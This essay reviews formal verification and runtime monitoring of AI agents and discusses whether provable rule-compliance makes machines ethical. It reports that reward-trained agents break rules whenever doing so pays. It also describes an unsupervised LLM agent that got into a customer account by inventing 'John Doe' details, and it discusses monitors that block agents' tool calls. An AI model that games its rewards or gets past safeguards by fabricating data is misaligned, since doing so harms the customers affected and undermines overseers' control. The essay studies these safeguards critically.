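In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and learns a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, points to the "restraining bolt", a method named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. It makes the agent obey rules written in LTL. An automaton built from each rule tracks what the agent has done so far, and the agent earns extra reward for following the rule.

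An agent trained with a reward of this kind learns to break the rule whenever doing so gains more points than the penalty takes away. Suppose a delivery robot loses one point for every minute it travels, and crossing a playground saves three minutes. If the penalty for crossing is two points, the best policy is to cross, because the robot still gains a point. A penalty of four points makes the detour the better choice, but only until roadworks make it six minutes longer than the direct way. The designer can raise the penalty, but would have to know the longest detour in advance to set it high enough.

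Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues avoid this in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) by keeping the norms out of the reward. A theorem prover for a logic of duties with exceptions works out which actions comply with the norms at each moment, and the learned policy chooses among those. If no action complies, the supervisor looks for the least bad one, much as Ethan does. They tested the supervisor on a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player must not eat ghosts.

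Shea-Blymyer and Abbas extended their logic of obligation to learned policies in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). One of their algorithms checks whether a policy gives the agent the obligations that its designer intended, and another modifies the policy until it meets them. Both need a finite model of the agent's decisions. For a neural policy, someone has to build that model first, and the results apply to the policy only to the extent that the model matches it.

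An agent may also keep learning after its maker has verified it. Costantini argues that proofs before use are then not enough, since the agent may acquire rules and goals that nobody has examined. Costantini proposes that the agent run checks on itself. Each check specifies some past events, a property that should then hold for a certain time, events that would cancel the check, and a repair. For example, a care robot might check that it gives no reminders for an hour after the user asks for quiet, unless the smoke alarm sounds. If it gives one anyway, it disables the plan responsible.

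Costantini would also let rules learned in context override built-in behaviour. That could correct a bad rule like the one that kept the smart home dark, but a proof that the agent follows its built-in rules would no longer describe what it does.

### Checking a plan before the agent acts

A plan written by a language model can be verified even if the model itself cannot. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), a language model translates a planning problem and a proposed plan from ordinary English into input for the NuSMV model checker. Each fact becomes a true-or-false variable, each action becomes a change of state with its preconditions as guards, and a counter keeps the steps in order. The goal becomes a formula of the form ◇goal ("the goal is eventually reached"), and NuSMV checks whether the plan satisfies it.

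Ramani and colleagues compared this with simply asking the same model whether the plan was valid:

| Model and method | Translations NuSMV could not use | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% |
| GPT-5, with NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | – | 80.37% |
| GPT-5, asked directly | – | 99.59% |

If unusable translations count as failures, GPT-5 with the model checker was correct about 89% of the time and made many more mistakes than GPT-5 alone. It also took three times as long. Most of its mistakes were harmless, because it rejected valid plans far more often than it accepted invalid ones.

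Ramani and colleagues defend translating plans and checking them with NuSMV by arguing that a direct answer comes with no formal guarantee. But the guarantee applies to the translated plan, and they report that some translations passed the check without fully reflecting what the original plan was meant to do. In those cases, NuSMV's result was correct for the translation but did not verify the original plan.

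He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, remove one translation by having the language model write its plan in a small formal language from the start. One of their test settings is an airline's customer service, where an agent must check that no flight on a reservation has already departed before it cancels the reservation. With the past operator from the traffic rules, here without a time limit, the rule is roughly

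□(cancel(*r*) → O confirmed_unflown(*r*))

In their example, the model drafts a plan that looks up the reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The plan never checks whether any flight has already departed, though each step looks sensible. The Dafny prover detects this before the agent calls any tool, and the model gets up to eight attempts to repair the plan. Dafny also checks that every tool receives valid inputs and that the plan cannot get stuck.

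An agent may still depart from its verified plan, so a separate monitor checks each tool call against the same rules and blocks any that would break one. On the airline tasks, checking the plans lowered the number of violations from 13 to 10 for agents using GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 for agents using Gemini 3 Flash. With the monitor, neither group committed any.

The plan also shows the agent what to do instead when the monitor blocks a call. Checking the plan can cover duties that blocking cannot enforce, such as reading a file back after writing it. An agent that never reads the file back takes no forbidden step, but the prover can reject a plan that ends without this step.

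He and colleagues recorded no violations across 207 tasks and four language models, but they counted violations using the same rules that the monitor enforces, so that result means little by itself. The task completion rates are more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of airline tasks completed without a violation rose from 52% to 88%. On a harder set of tasks with files and documents, that share rose from 11.6% to 18.6%, but without any safeguards the agent had completed 30.2% of those tasks, most of them by breaking a rule.

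### Blocking one action at a time

The enforcer in the rehabilitation centre changed a robot's actions at runtime. Similar programs for language-model agents check each proposed action just before the agent takes it, so they don't need a plan.

In AgentSpec, a rule language from Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), every rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule for a household robot applies whenever it is about to pour something. The robot stops if the target is not on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. When told to fill a mug and pour the water onto a laptop, the robot fills the mug and finds the laptop, but stops before pouring.

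Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. The rules reduced this to zero in all ten categories, but the share of safe tasks it completed also fell, from 58.62% to 54.26%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the result shows that such rules work for dangers somebody has listed. When OpenAI's o1, a language model, wrote the rules from a few examples, they caught 70.96% of the dangerous cases.

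A refusal can leave an agent without guidance on how to continue. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that intervenes earlier, while the model is still composing its tool call. A solver checks whether the call would break a rule given everything the agent has done so far, and if it would, the system makes the model generate another. In one test, a customer insists on a refund to a PayPal account, although the shop's policy allows only the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions but still tried to send the money to PayPal. With the solver in place, the model refused the request and passed the case to a human.

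In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report much worse results from blocking. They tested two small open models on airline and shop tasks. Each model checked its own proposed actions under separate instructions, without any formal proof. For one model on the shop tasks, this check intercepted 94.1% of rule-breaking actions, but fewer than 1% of the tasks were completed successfully without a violation.

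In this study, the models safely completed between 0% and 2.6% of tasks without a verifier and between 0% and 5.3% with one. Blocking rarely helped, but there was hardly any safe success for it to reduce. Dantas and colleagues take the study as evidence that enforcement reduces safe success, because blocked agents look for another unsafe way to the goal, but the results don't show such a reduction.

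There is also little evidence that agents evaded the verifiers. In the main example, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, got into an account and completed the task. That agent had no verifier, so it was not reacting to a block. The clearest drawback of the verifiers was extra computation, since agents with them processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

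A probabilistic monitor accepts some violations from the start. ProbGuard, which Dantas and colleagues describe, learns from past runs how likely each situation is to lead to an unsafe one and intervenes when the risk gets too high. Side by side, the results look like this:

| Study and setting | Violations | Useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, household robot | Dangerous tasks carried out: none | Safe tasks completed: 58.62% → 54.26% |
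| Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Conformance to the rules: 77.4% → 100% | Tasks completed within the rules: 71.8% → 75.2% |
| He and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, airline | Tasks without a violation: 82% → 100% | Tasks completed within the rules: 52% → 88% |
| Sah and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B, shop | Forbidden actions intercepted: 94.1% | Tasks completed within the rules: under 1% |
| ProbGuard, household robot | Unsafe behaviour: down 65.37% | Tasks completed: 80.4% |

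The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Still, the agents did more useful work in the two studies where the system helped them find a permitted alternative, but those studies also used much stronger models than Sah and colleagues did, which may explain part of the difference.

### Learning the ranking and checking the result

All of these systems enforce rules that people wrote or approved. Developers who would rather have a system learn its ethics from examples, as GenEth does, can use a hybrid that stores what it learns in symbols that existing tools can check. Dennis and Fisher are hopeful about this kind of hybrid.

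If a policy has only a few principles, a maker could verify the agent before the system learns how to rank them. The intruder scenario had four principles, which have only 75 possible rankings, including ties. Checking four properties took AJPF at most 100 seconds, so the maker could test the agent with every ranking in about two hours, provided a program wrote the matching properties for each one. If every check passed, the maker would know that the agent would follow whichever ranking the system learned later.

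The maker would not know whether the learned ranking was good. If the pilots who supplied the examples were careless about farm animals, the system would learn to be careless too, and the proof would still succeed. Scenarios with an agreed answer could reveal the problem, as they can for a ranking written by hand.

### Classifiers already in use

Some learned systems classify people rather than choose actions. Priya and Rao applied their deontic temporal logic to COMPAS, which American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and to a program that predicts who will repay a loan. According to *Formal Raising*, they wrote requirements such as fairness and explainability as obligations that hold over time, then used an automated theorem prover to check the systems against them. Both systems failed some of the fairness and non-discrimination requirements.

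Someone has to measure how COMPAS treats two groups of defendants from its outputs and give the prover the result as a premise, because logic alone cannot establish it. The logic then makes explicit which obligation the measured behaviour breaks, and anyone can dispute the definition of fairness. The conclusion applies only to the people in the data, so someone would have to measure again if the court started to see different defendants.

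### Properties as part of a model's upbringing

Drechsler and Plump, whose program compares actions by counting violations from the highest priority down, want to introduce formal properties much earlier. They build on "model raising", a proposal by Aydin and colleagues to include values in a language model's training from the beginning instead of adding them afterwards. *Formal Raising* adds explicit properties that a program can check during development, during evaluation and when the model acts.

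Their reason is that ordinary training only makes bad behaviour less likely, whereas a proved property rules it out within the modelled system. The properties could also guide training, because each tie the comparison program reports marks a gap that developers can address with new training examples.

This is still a proposal. Drechsler and Plump implemented the comparison program but not the training, so there is no evidence yet that a model trained this way behaves better.

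They acknowledge that the comparison depends on how the options are labelled. In one example, an assistant can push a user towards a decision with misleading emotional pressure, or give the facts and a recommendation and leave the choice to the user. The program prefers the second option because somebody or something has labelled the first as manipulative. Without that label, the program may select the manipulative answer while still following its rules correctly. They write that the guarantee is "conditional on the semantic abstraction", meaning the step that turns a real conversation into true-or-false labels. The low-fuel aircraft had the same weakness when its planner labelled an occupied field as empty. Whether a field is occupied is a matter of fact, but people often disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

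### From proving to specifying

Proofs are becoming much easier to produce. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody needs to read those lines, because the checker accepts only valid steps, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

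The same ability could remove some of the limits described so far. AJPF could not finish checking the robot's choice between three tasks until the researchers added assumptions, which they justified only with an informal argument. An AI might now turn that argument into a machine-checked proof for any number of tasks. It might also help with long plans. Dantas and colleagues report that current verified systems handle 5 to 30 actions, whereas software agents may take hundreds.

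But the Riemann hypothesis fits into one sentence, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning since the nineteenth century. Nobody can write an equally precise specification for a neural network that looks for people on the ground, because it would have to define a person in terms of pixel brightness. Engineers train a network because they cannot write that definition.

People can write rules about tool calls in formal language, but they often get them wrong, and so do language models. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into PDDL, a standard language for such problems. Its output was grammatical 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. In a separate test of translation into LTL, accuracy was 44.4% without help and 86.11% when a user could clear up ambiguities. These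 are old models, and current ones probably do better. The tests also required a correct translation to compare against, which doesn't exist for a new rule.

He and colleagues had a language model draft the rules, which people then corrected clause by clause. This took only a few hours for each setting and produced between 24 and 41 formulas, although the policies already existed in writing. When the researchers later audited the results, they still found wrongly encoded and missing rules.

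The refund rule contains a slip of this kind. The shop's policy allows a refund to an *existing* gift card in the customer's account. The formula printed by Kamath and colleagues allows any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so an invented card would pass unless the refund tool makes its own check. Another of their printed formulas is too strict. The shop lets customers identify themselves by email address or by name and postcode, but the formula accepts only the email address. An AI could prove that an agent conforms perfectly to both formulas even if the agent pays a refund to a card that does not exist and turns away a customer who gave a name and postcode. If the formulas came with a plain-English translation, somebody who handles refunds every day would be more likely than a logician to notice these errors.

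## Does provable compliance make a machine's choices ethically adequate?

Suppose that nothing has gone wrong. The program is correct, its sensors work, every rule means what its authors intended, and the maker has proved that the machine will always follow its code. Whether its choices are ethically adequate still depends on what people expect of them. There are at least three standards:

- **Code:** the choice follows rules that the people concerned have accepted.
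- **Results:** the choice turns out acceptably.
- **Reasons:** the machine makes the choice for good reasons.

Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* that a cash machine can treat its users acceptably without any ethical reasoning, and that people who can reason about ethics often behave badly anyway. Model checking deals directly only with the code, so proving that a machine's reasoning complies with a rule does not by itself show that the machine will behave acceptably.

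### A locked car and a stroke patient

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, describe a couple who have been drinking at home. An argument turns violent and the woman runs to her car. Its breathalyser lock detects alcohol and stops the car from starting, exactly as its rule requires, which leaves her trapped with her attacker.

Conversely, a machine can do the right thing by breaking its rule. The robot in the rehabilitation centre must not share a patient's data without consent. Suppose a patient who never gave consent collapses, and the ambulance crew suspects a stroke. Treatment depends on when the stroke began, and the patient's smartwatch recorded when they stopped moving. Showing the crew that record would violate the rule, but hardly anyone would want the robot to withhold it.

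| Standard | The lock stops the car | The robot shares the record |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Met | Not met |
| Results | Probably not met | Met |
| Reasons | Not met | Depends on why the robot shared it |

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins note that the woman in the first case might have crashed and hurt two other people, so the results of that case are only probable. The people who wrote the rule had a good reason for it, but the lock responds only to alcohol. The robot might have shared the record because a bug skipped the consent check, in which case it would also have shown the record to a nosy neighbour. If it shared the record because it believed the patient's life was in danger, that danger at least played a part in the choice.

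The verdict on the lock also depends on whether one judges the case or the rule. An emergency button would have let the woman drive away, but it would also let any drunk driver who pressed it do the same. If the lock without a button stops a thousand drunk drivers for every person it traps, a legislator might reasonably consider it the best rule available, even if it gives the wrong answer in a particular case such as hers.

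### Whose order of values?

People disagree about which values matter most, so it is unclear what would make a ranking of them correct. Dennis and Fisher accept this, writing that without an agreed philosophical framework, such a system can at best be expected to produce the right outcome most of the time. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, concede that choosing a set of principles settles long-standing philosophical disputes in an ad hoc way.

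Cave and colleagues put the disagreement in mathematical terms. Value monists believe all possible actions have a total order, while value pluralists believe the order is only partial, because some values cannot be measured against each other. If the pluralists are right, some dilemmas have no solution. A machine with a total ranking will still produce an answer to them, and the proof will show that the answer follows from the ranking.

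The best reply is that people can at least read and dispute a written ranking. Dennis and Fisher remark that people tolerate a satnav that picks a strange route without explanation, but would be less likely to accept a system that violated their privacy without one. A designer still has to make ethical choices if the machine learns its ethics. Charisi and colleagues point out that somebody has to decide which features of the data a learning system uses. If those features include the consequences of actions but not the motives, the designer has already taken a side in moral philosophy.

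Formal notation also removes some ambiguity. Charisi and colleagues report a planned German policy for cars under which property damage "takes always precedence over personal injury". This presumably means a car should damage property rather than injure a person, but a reader could take it to mean property matters more. A numbered ranking with a stated direction would prevent that misreading.

Being able to dispute a ranking doesn't make it right, and it is little help to someone who never sees the ranking, such as a person in a field under the aircraft. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that machines could be better than people at moral decisions only if there were a standard of moral truth to judge them by. Cave and colleagues require less, observing that societies often act together despite deep disagreement because people accept courts, votes and public consultations as legitimate ways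 to settle what to do. On this view, a regulator needs a ranking that came from a fair procedure and can be revised through one. Such a ranking is enough to call the code accepted, though a fair procedure can still produce a bad code.

There may be no such compromise yet for some decisions. Replying to van Wynsberghe and Robbins in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Susan and Michael Anderson recommend keeping people involved where the ethics is not agreed. But if a pilotless aircraft were low on fuel, there would be no time to consult anyone.

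### Can a code contain moral judgement?

Even people who agree about values may be unable to write them down completely. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argued that no reasonably adult moral outlook can be reduced to a set of rules. He thought that any set of rules, however subtle, would meet cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong".

The maker of the breathalyser lock, for example, could add an exception for people fleeing violence, but that wouldn't help somebody fleeing a wildfire. An exception for any danger to life would cover both, but the lock would then have to judge what counts as a danger, which is the kind of judgement the rule was supposed to replace.

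Ethan, the program for aircraft emergencies, draws on W. D. Ross's theory of *prima facie* duties, which hold unless a more important duty conflicts with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Ross did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what a person should do once all the duties are considered. Ethan's fixed ranking for each context is such a principle.

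Jonathan Dancy doubts that a given consideration always counts in the same direction. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an action, but when a boy squashes worms for fun, Dancy argues, his pleasure counts against it. A robot that follows Asimov's laws has a similar difficulty with orders. A resident's order to fetch the jewellery box is a reason to fetch it, but a burglar's is not. The designer can restrict the rule to authorised people, but Dancy would expect another exception.

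The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser use this idea to argue against autonomous weapons. According to *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog essay about their paper, they argue that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if somebody can codify that judgement, and that nobody can. The essay questions the first premise, because a machine might infer its own principles from a large set of examples or emulate a human brain. But either method would give up the explicit rules that a model checker needs, so engineers can currently prove the least about the machines with the best chance of escaping McDowell's objection.

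A more useful reply for verification is that many machines need very little moral judgement. Cave and colleagues describe an automated factory that must shut down whenever a person enters the production floor. Detecting the person may be hard, but the decision to shut down is trivial. They reserve the term "moral complexity" for cases where ethicists cannot state a fully specific principle and the machine may face an open-ended range of morally different situations. This complexity can come from conflicting duties, such as protecting a patient's health and respecting their autonomy, or from uncertainty, as when a machine has to weigh the risk of a false alarm against the risk of missing a real danger.

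This reply works for the factory, but a domain can be less narrow than it looks. A breathalyser lock has one sensor, one rule and two possible actions, but the lives of the people who use the car make its use morally complex. A designer therefore has to examine where a machine will be used and by whom, as well as how many things it can do.

Rules also make behavior predictable, whether or not they capture morality. *Ethics without Principles*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Dancy's book of that name, considers the objection that people need shared principles to rely on each other. Dancy answers that we can rely on people by and large to do what is right, just as we rely on them to act sensibly without first agreeing on principles of rationality. That is plausible for people because everyone has long experience of them, but a regulator has no such experience of a new machine.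 Even a follower of Dancy could therefore want the machine to have fixed rules, and accept some wrong answers in order to know beforehand what it will do.

### Conforming without moral reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also object that a machine may do the right thing without doing it *because* it is right. They distinguish empirical mistakes about the facts, such as taking a civilian for a soldier; practical mistakes in execution, such as acting too late; and moral mistakes, which are failures to be guided by the right moral judgement. They accept that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people, but think machines would still make moral ones.

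The blog essay tests this by comparing a human soldier with a machine. The soldier has sound moral judgement but is slow and often misidentifies targets, so he chooses a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. The machine cannot act for moral reasons but chooses such a target 5% of the time. Preferring the soldier because he acts for moral reasons means accepting 15 more morally inappropriate targets in every hundred. People who judge by results would choose the machine. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* takes this view of military robots, for which the goal is to do better than the average human soldier, not to be morally perfect.

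Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that the ethics of war requires combatants to act for the right reasons. Many people would be uneasy about a soldier who felt nothing for anyone and merely followed the rules, even if he followed them well. Purves et al. consider this a serious but not absolute objection to autonomous weapons, since a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

The Liverpool method answers part of the objection, because it verifies the agent's beliefs and goals as well as its behaviour. An agent that always lands at the nearest site would make the same choice as Ethan if that site happened to be an empty road. But the model checker also covers cases in which the nearest site is a field with people in it, and the agent would fail those. An agent that passes in every case must be choosing according to what it believes about harm, rather than behaving well by coincidence.

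The agent avoids the field because it believes people are there, but this still falls short of acting for a moral reason, since nothing in the agent represents why hitting people is bad. If a programmer replaced the label "people" with "item 5" throughout the program, the policy and the formulas, the agent would make the same choices and every proof would still succeed.

Whether anything important is missing depends partly on what a belief is, and Cave and colleagues describe two views. On the instrumentalist view, a machine has beliefs and desires if explaining its behaviour that way is useful, so a BDI agent easily qualifies. On the realist view, it also needs something like understanding or consciousness, which a list of formulas does not supply. They add that many philosophers consider beliefs and desires in the instrumentalist sense too weak to give a machine responsibilities or rights.

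Verified beliefs are more clearly useful for explaining a decision afterwards. Cave and colleagues want a machine's explanations to reflect the process that produced its decision, not to be "just-so" stories. A BDI agent can do this, since the belief it reports is the one it used to select its plan. People can then argue about whether that belief was a good reason for the plan, even if the agent is unable to.

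To a person on the ground, it matters far more that the aircraft misses them than why. In Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), Winfield conceded that a "minimally ethical" robot would probably not satisfy a moral philosopher, but thought it worth building anyway. But reasons matter in practice when a rule stops serving its purpose. Someone who understands why drunk people should not drive would also see why the woman in the car might have to drive drunk. Some patients also want concern as well as good treatment, and formal verification can prove that a care robot will always encourage them, but not that it cares whether they recover.

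### Who sets the order, and who answers for it?

Someone must have the authority to impose a ranking. In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik include the question of who decides in the first challenge for machine ethics, then turn to the engineering. Charisi and colleagues list three groups that could decide. Regulators and standards bodies can set general requirements, designers can add stricter ones, and users can enter their own preferences.

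These candidates may want different things. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what a robot should do when an elderly person at home wants a fourth glass of wine. The person may want a servant, their family may want a guardian, and the manufacturer may want to avoid a lawsuit. Charisi and colleagues cite a poll on whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink, in which respondents' answers depended on who owned the robot. A proof can show that the robot follows its policy, but not which of these people should have written it.

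This is more serious in machines because a manufacturer's ranking affects every aircraft in its fleet, whereas a pilot's odd priorities affect only that pilot's flights. Cave and colleagues warn of "value imperialism", in which one group's values spread through a widely used program, possibly without anybody intending it. Verification cannot prevent this and makes the spread more uniform, because it removes errors that would have made some machines behave differently. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that consistency is a public good only if the right answers are known beforehand. Whoever controls the ranking also has a great deal of power. Vanderelst and Winfield made a helpful robot aggressive by changing only one line of code.

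Someone must also answer for the results. The Andersons do not think their machines could be morally responsible, and they welcome this because they want the people who designed and built a machine to be blamed for its unethical behaviour. If an aircraft hits somebody while following its policy, a proof can shift the blame from the agent's programmer to whoever approved the policy or built the planner.

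This works only if each of those people accepted responsibility for their part in advance. Otherwise the programmer can point to the regulator's approval, and the regulator can point to the proof. Answering for harm also involves more than taking the blame, and Cave and colleagues mention explanations, apologies and reparations. A company can pay reparations and its people can feel remorse, neither of which a machine can do.

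People may also lose the ability to take over from the machine. Cave and colleagues apply the "automation paradox" to ethics: a reliable machine hides the mistakes its users would have made, wears down their skills, and fails in the unusual cases where they need those skills most. Nurses who let a robot decide how hard to press patients to take their medicine may get little practice at deciding this themselves. When a case falls outside the robot's rules, the nurses will have to make an unusually hard decision. Better verification could make this worse, since people have less reason to stay in practice when the machine rarely fails.

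### Whether to use the machine at all

A model checker compares a machine's options, which never include keeping the machine out of service. A team can therefore spend years on how an aircraft should choose between hitting a crowd and hitting a power line without asking whether it should fly over the town.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think this question usually comes first. Society deals with dangerous tools by adding guards and limiting where people use them. Lawnmowers have blade covers, and people keep chainsaws out of daycare centres. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish between putting a machine in a morally charged situation and giving it a moral role. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, works where lives are at stake, but it only advises the operator, who decides.

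Several of the replies by Poulsen and colleagues challenge this. Fabio Fossa argues that if a job requires moral judgement from a person, a machine that does the job without supervision has taken over that moral role, whatever its designers call it. Ben Byford adds that human control is not always practical, because a car may have to react faster than its passenger can. Adam Poulsen points to the worldwide shortage of carers, though he would let robots make ethical decisions only in limited situations fixed in advance, and probably not in surgery.

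Each side is right about some machines. A route along a river would protect the people in the town more reliably than any ranking of landing sites, and it needs no theory of ethics. But an aircraft can run out of fuel on any route, and there may be walkers on the riverbank. Even after an operator removes the avoidable risks, something still has to choose between those that remain. A maker who has proved that the aircraft follows its ranking, but has not looked for a safer route, has done these steps in the wrong order.

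### A conditional guarantee or false authority?

Dennis and Slavkovik argue for proving compliance despite all this. They begin with Mark Twain's remark that man's knowledge of right and wrong proves his intellectual superiority to other creatures, while his ability to do wrong proves his moral inferiority to any that cannot. People often know what they should do but fail to do it because they are tired, frightened or selfish. A verified agent does not fail to follow its code in this way. The guarantee depends on the code and the agent's information, but an unverified machine depends on these too, and it might also break its code.

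Critics worry that people will misunderstand the guarantee. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins repeat the roboticist Noel Sharkey's description of "moral" as a linguistic Trojan horse, a word that brings in human ideas with no counterpart in the machine. A buyer told that a robot is ethical may think it cares about them. Charisi and colleagues, who support verification, also warn that marketing can lead customers to trust a system too much, even when the manufacturer gives proper disclaimers. Winfield expected users to trust a minimally ethical robot more and counted this as a benefit, but it is a danger if they trust the robot beyond the few situations its ethics covers.

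The title of Dennis and Slavkovik's article refers to machines that "cannot do wrong". People will remember that phrase rather than the article's narrower and accurate claim that a model checker can verify that a system always chooses options that fit "a given code of ethics based on the information that it has". The breathalyser lock could meet that standard.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose a moratorium on selling robots advertised as having ethical reasoning skills, and want makers to call their products safe robots instead. But "safe" would also be misleading. Many rules for care robots protect privacy or dignity, and a robot can follow all of them and still injure someone. It would be more accurate for the maker to name the code the machine follows and the condition under which it applies. "This car will not start if its sensor detects alcohol on the driver's breath" says no more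 than a proof could support, and it lets a buyer think of situations in which the car should start anyway.
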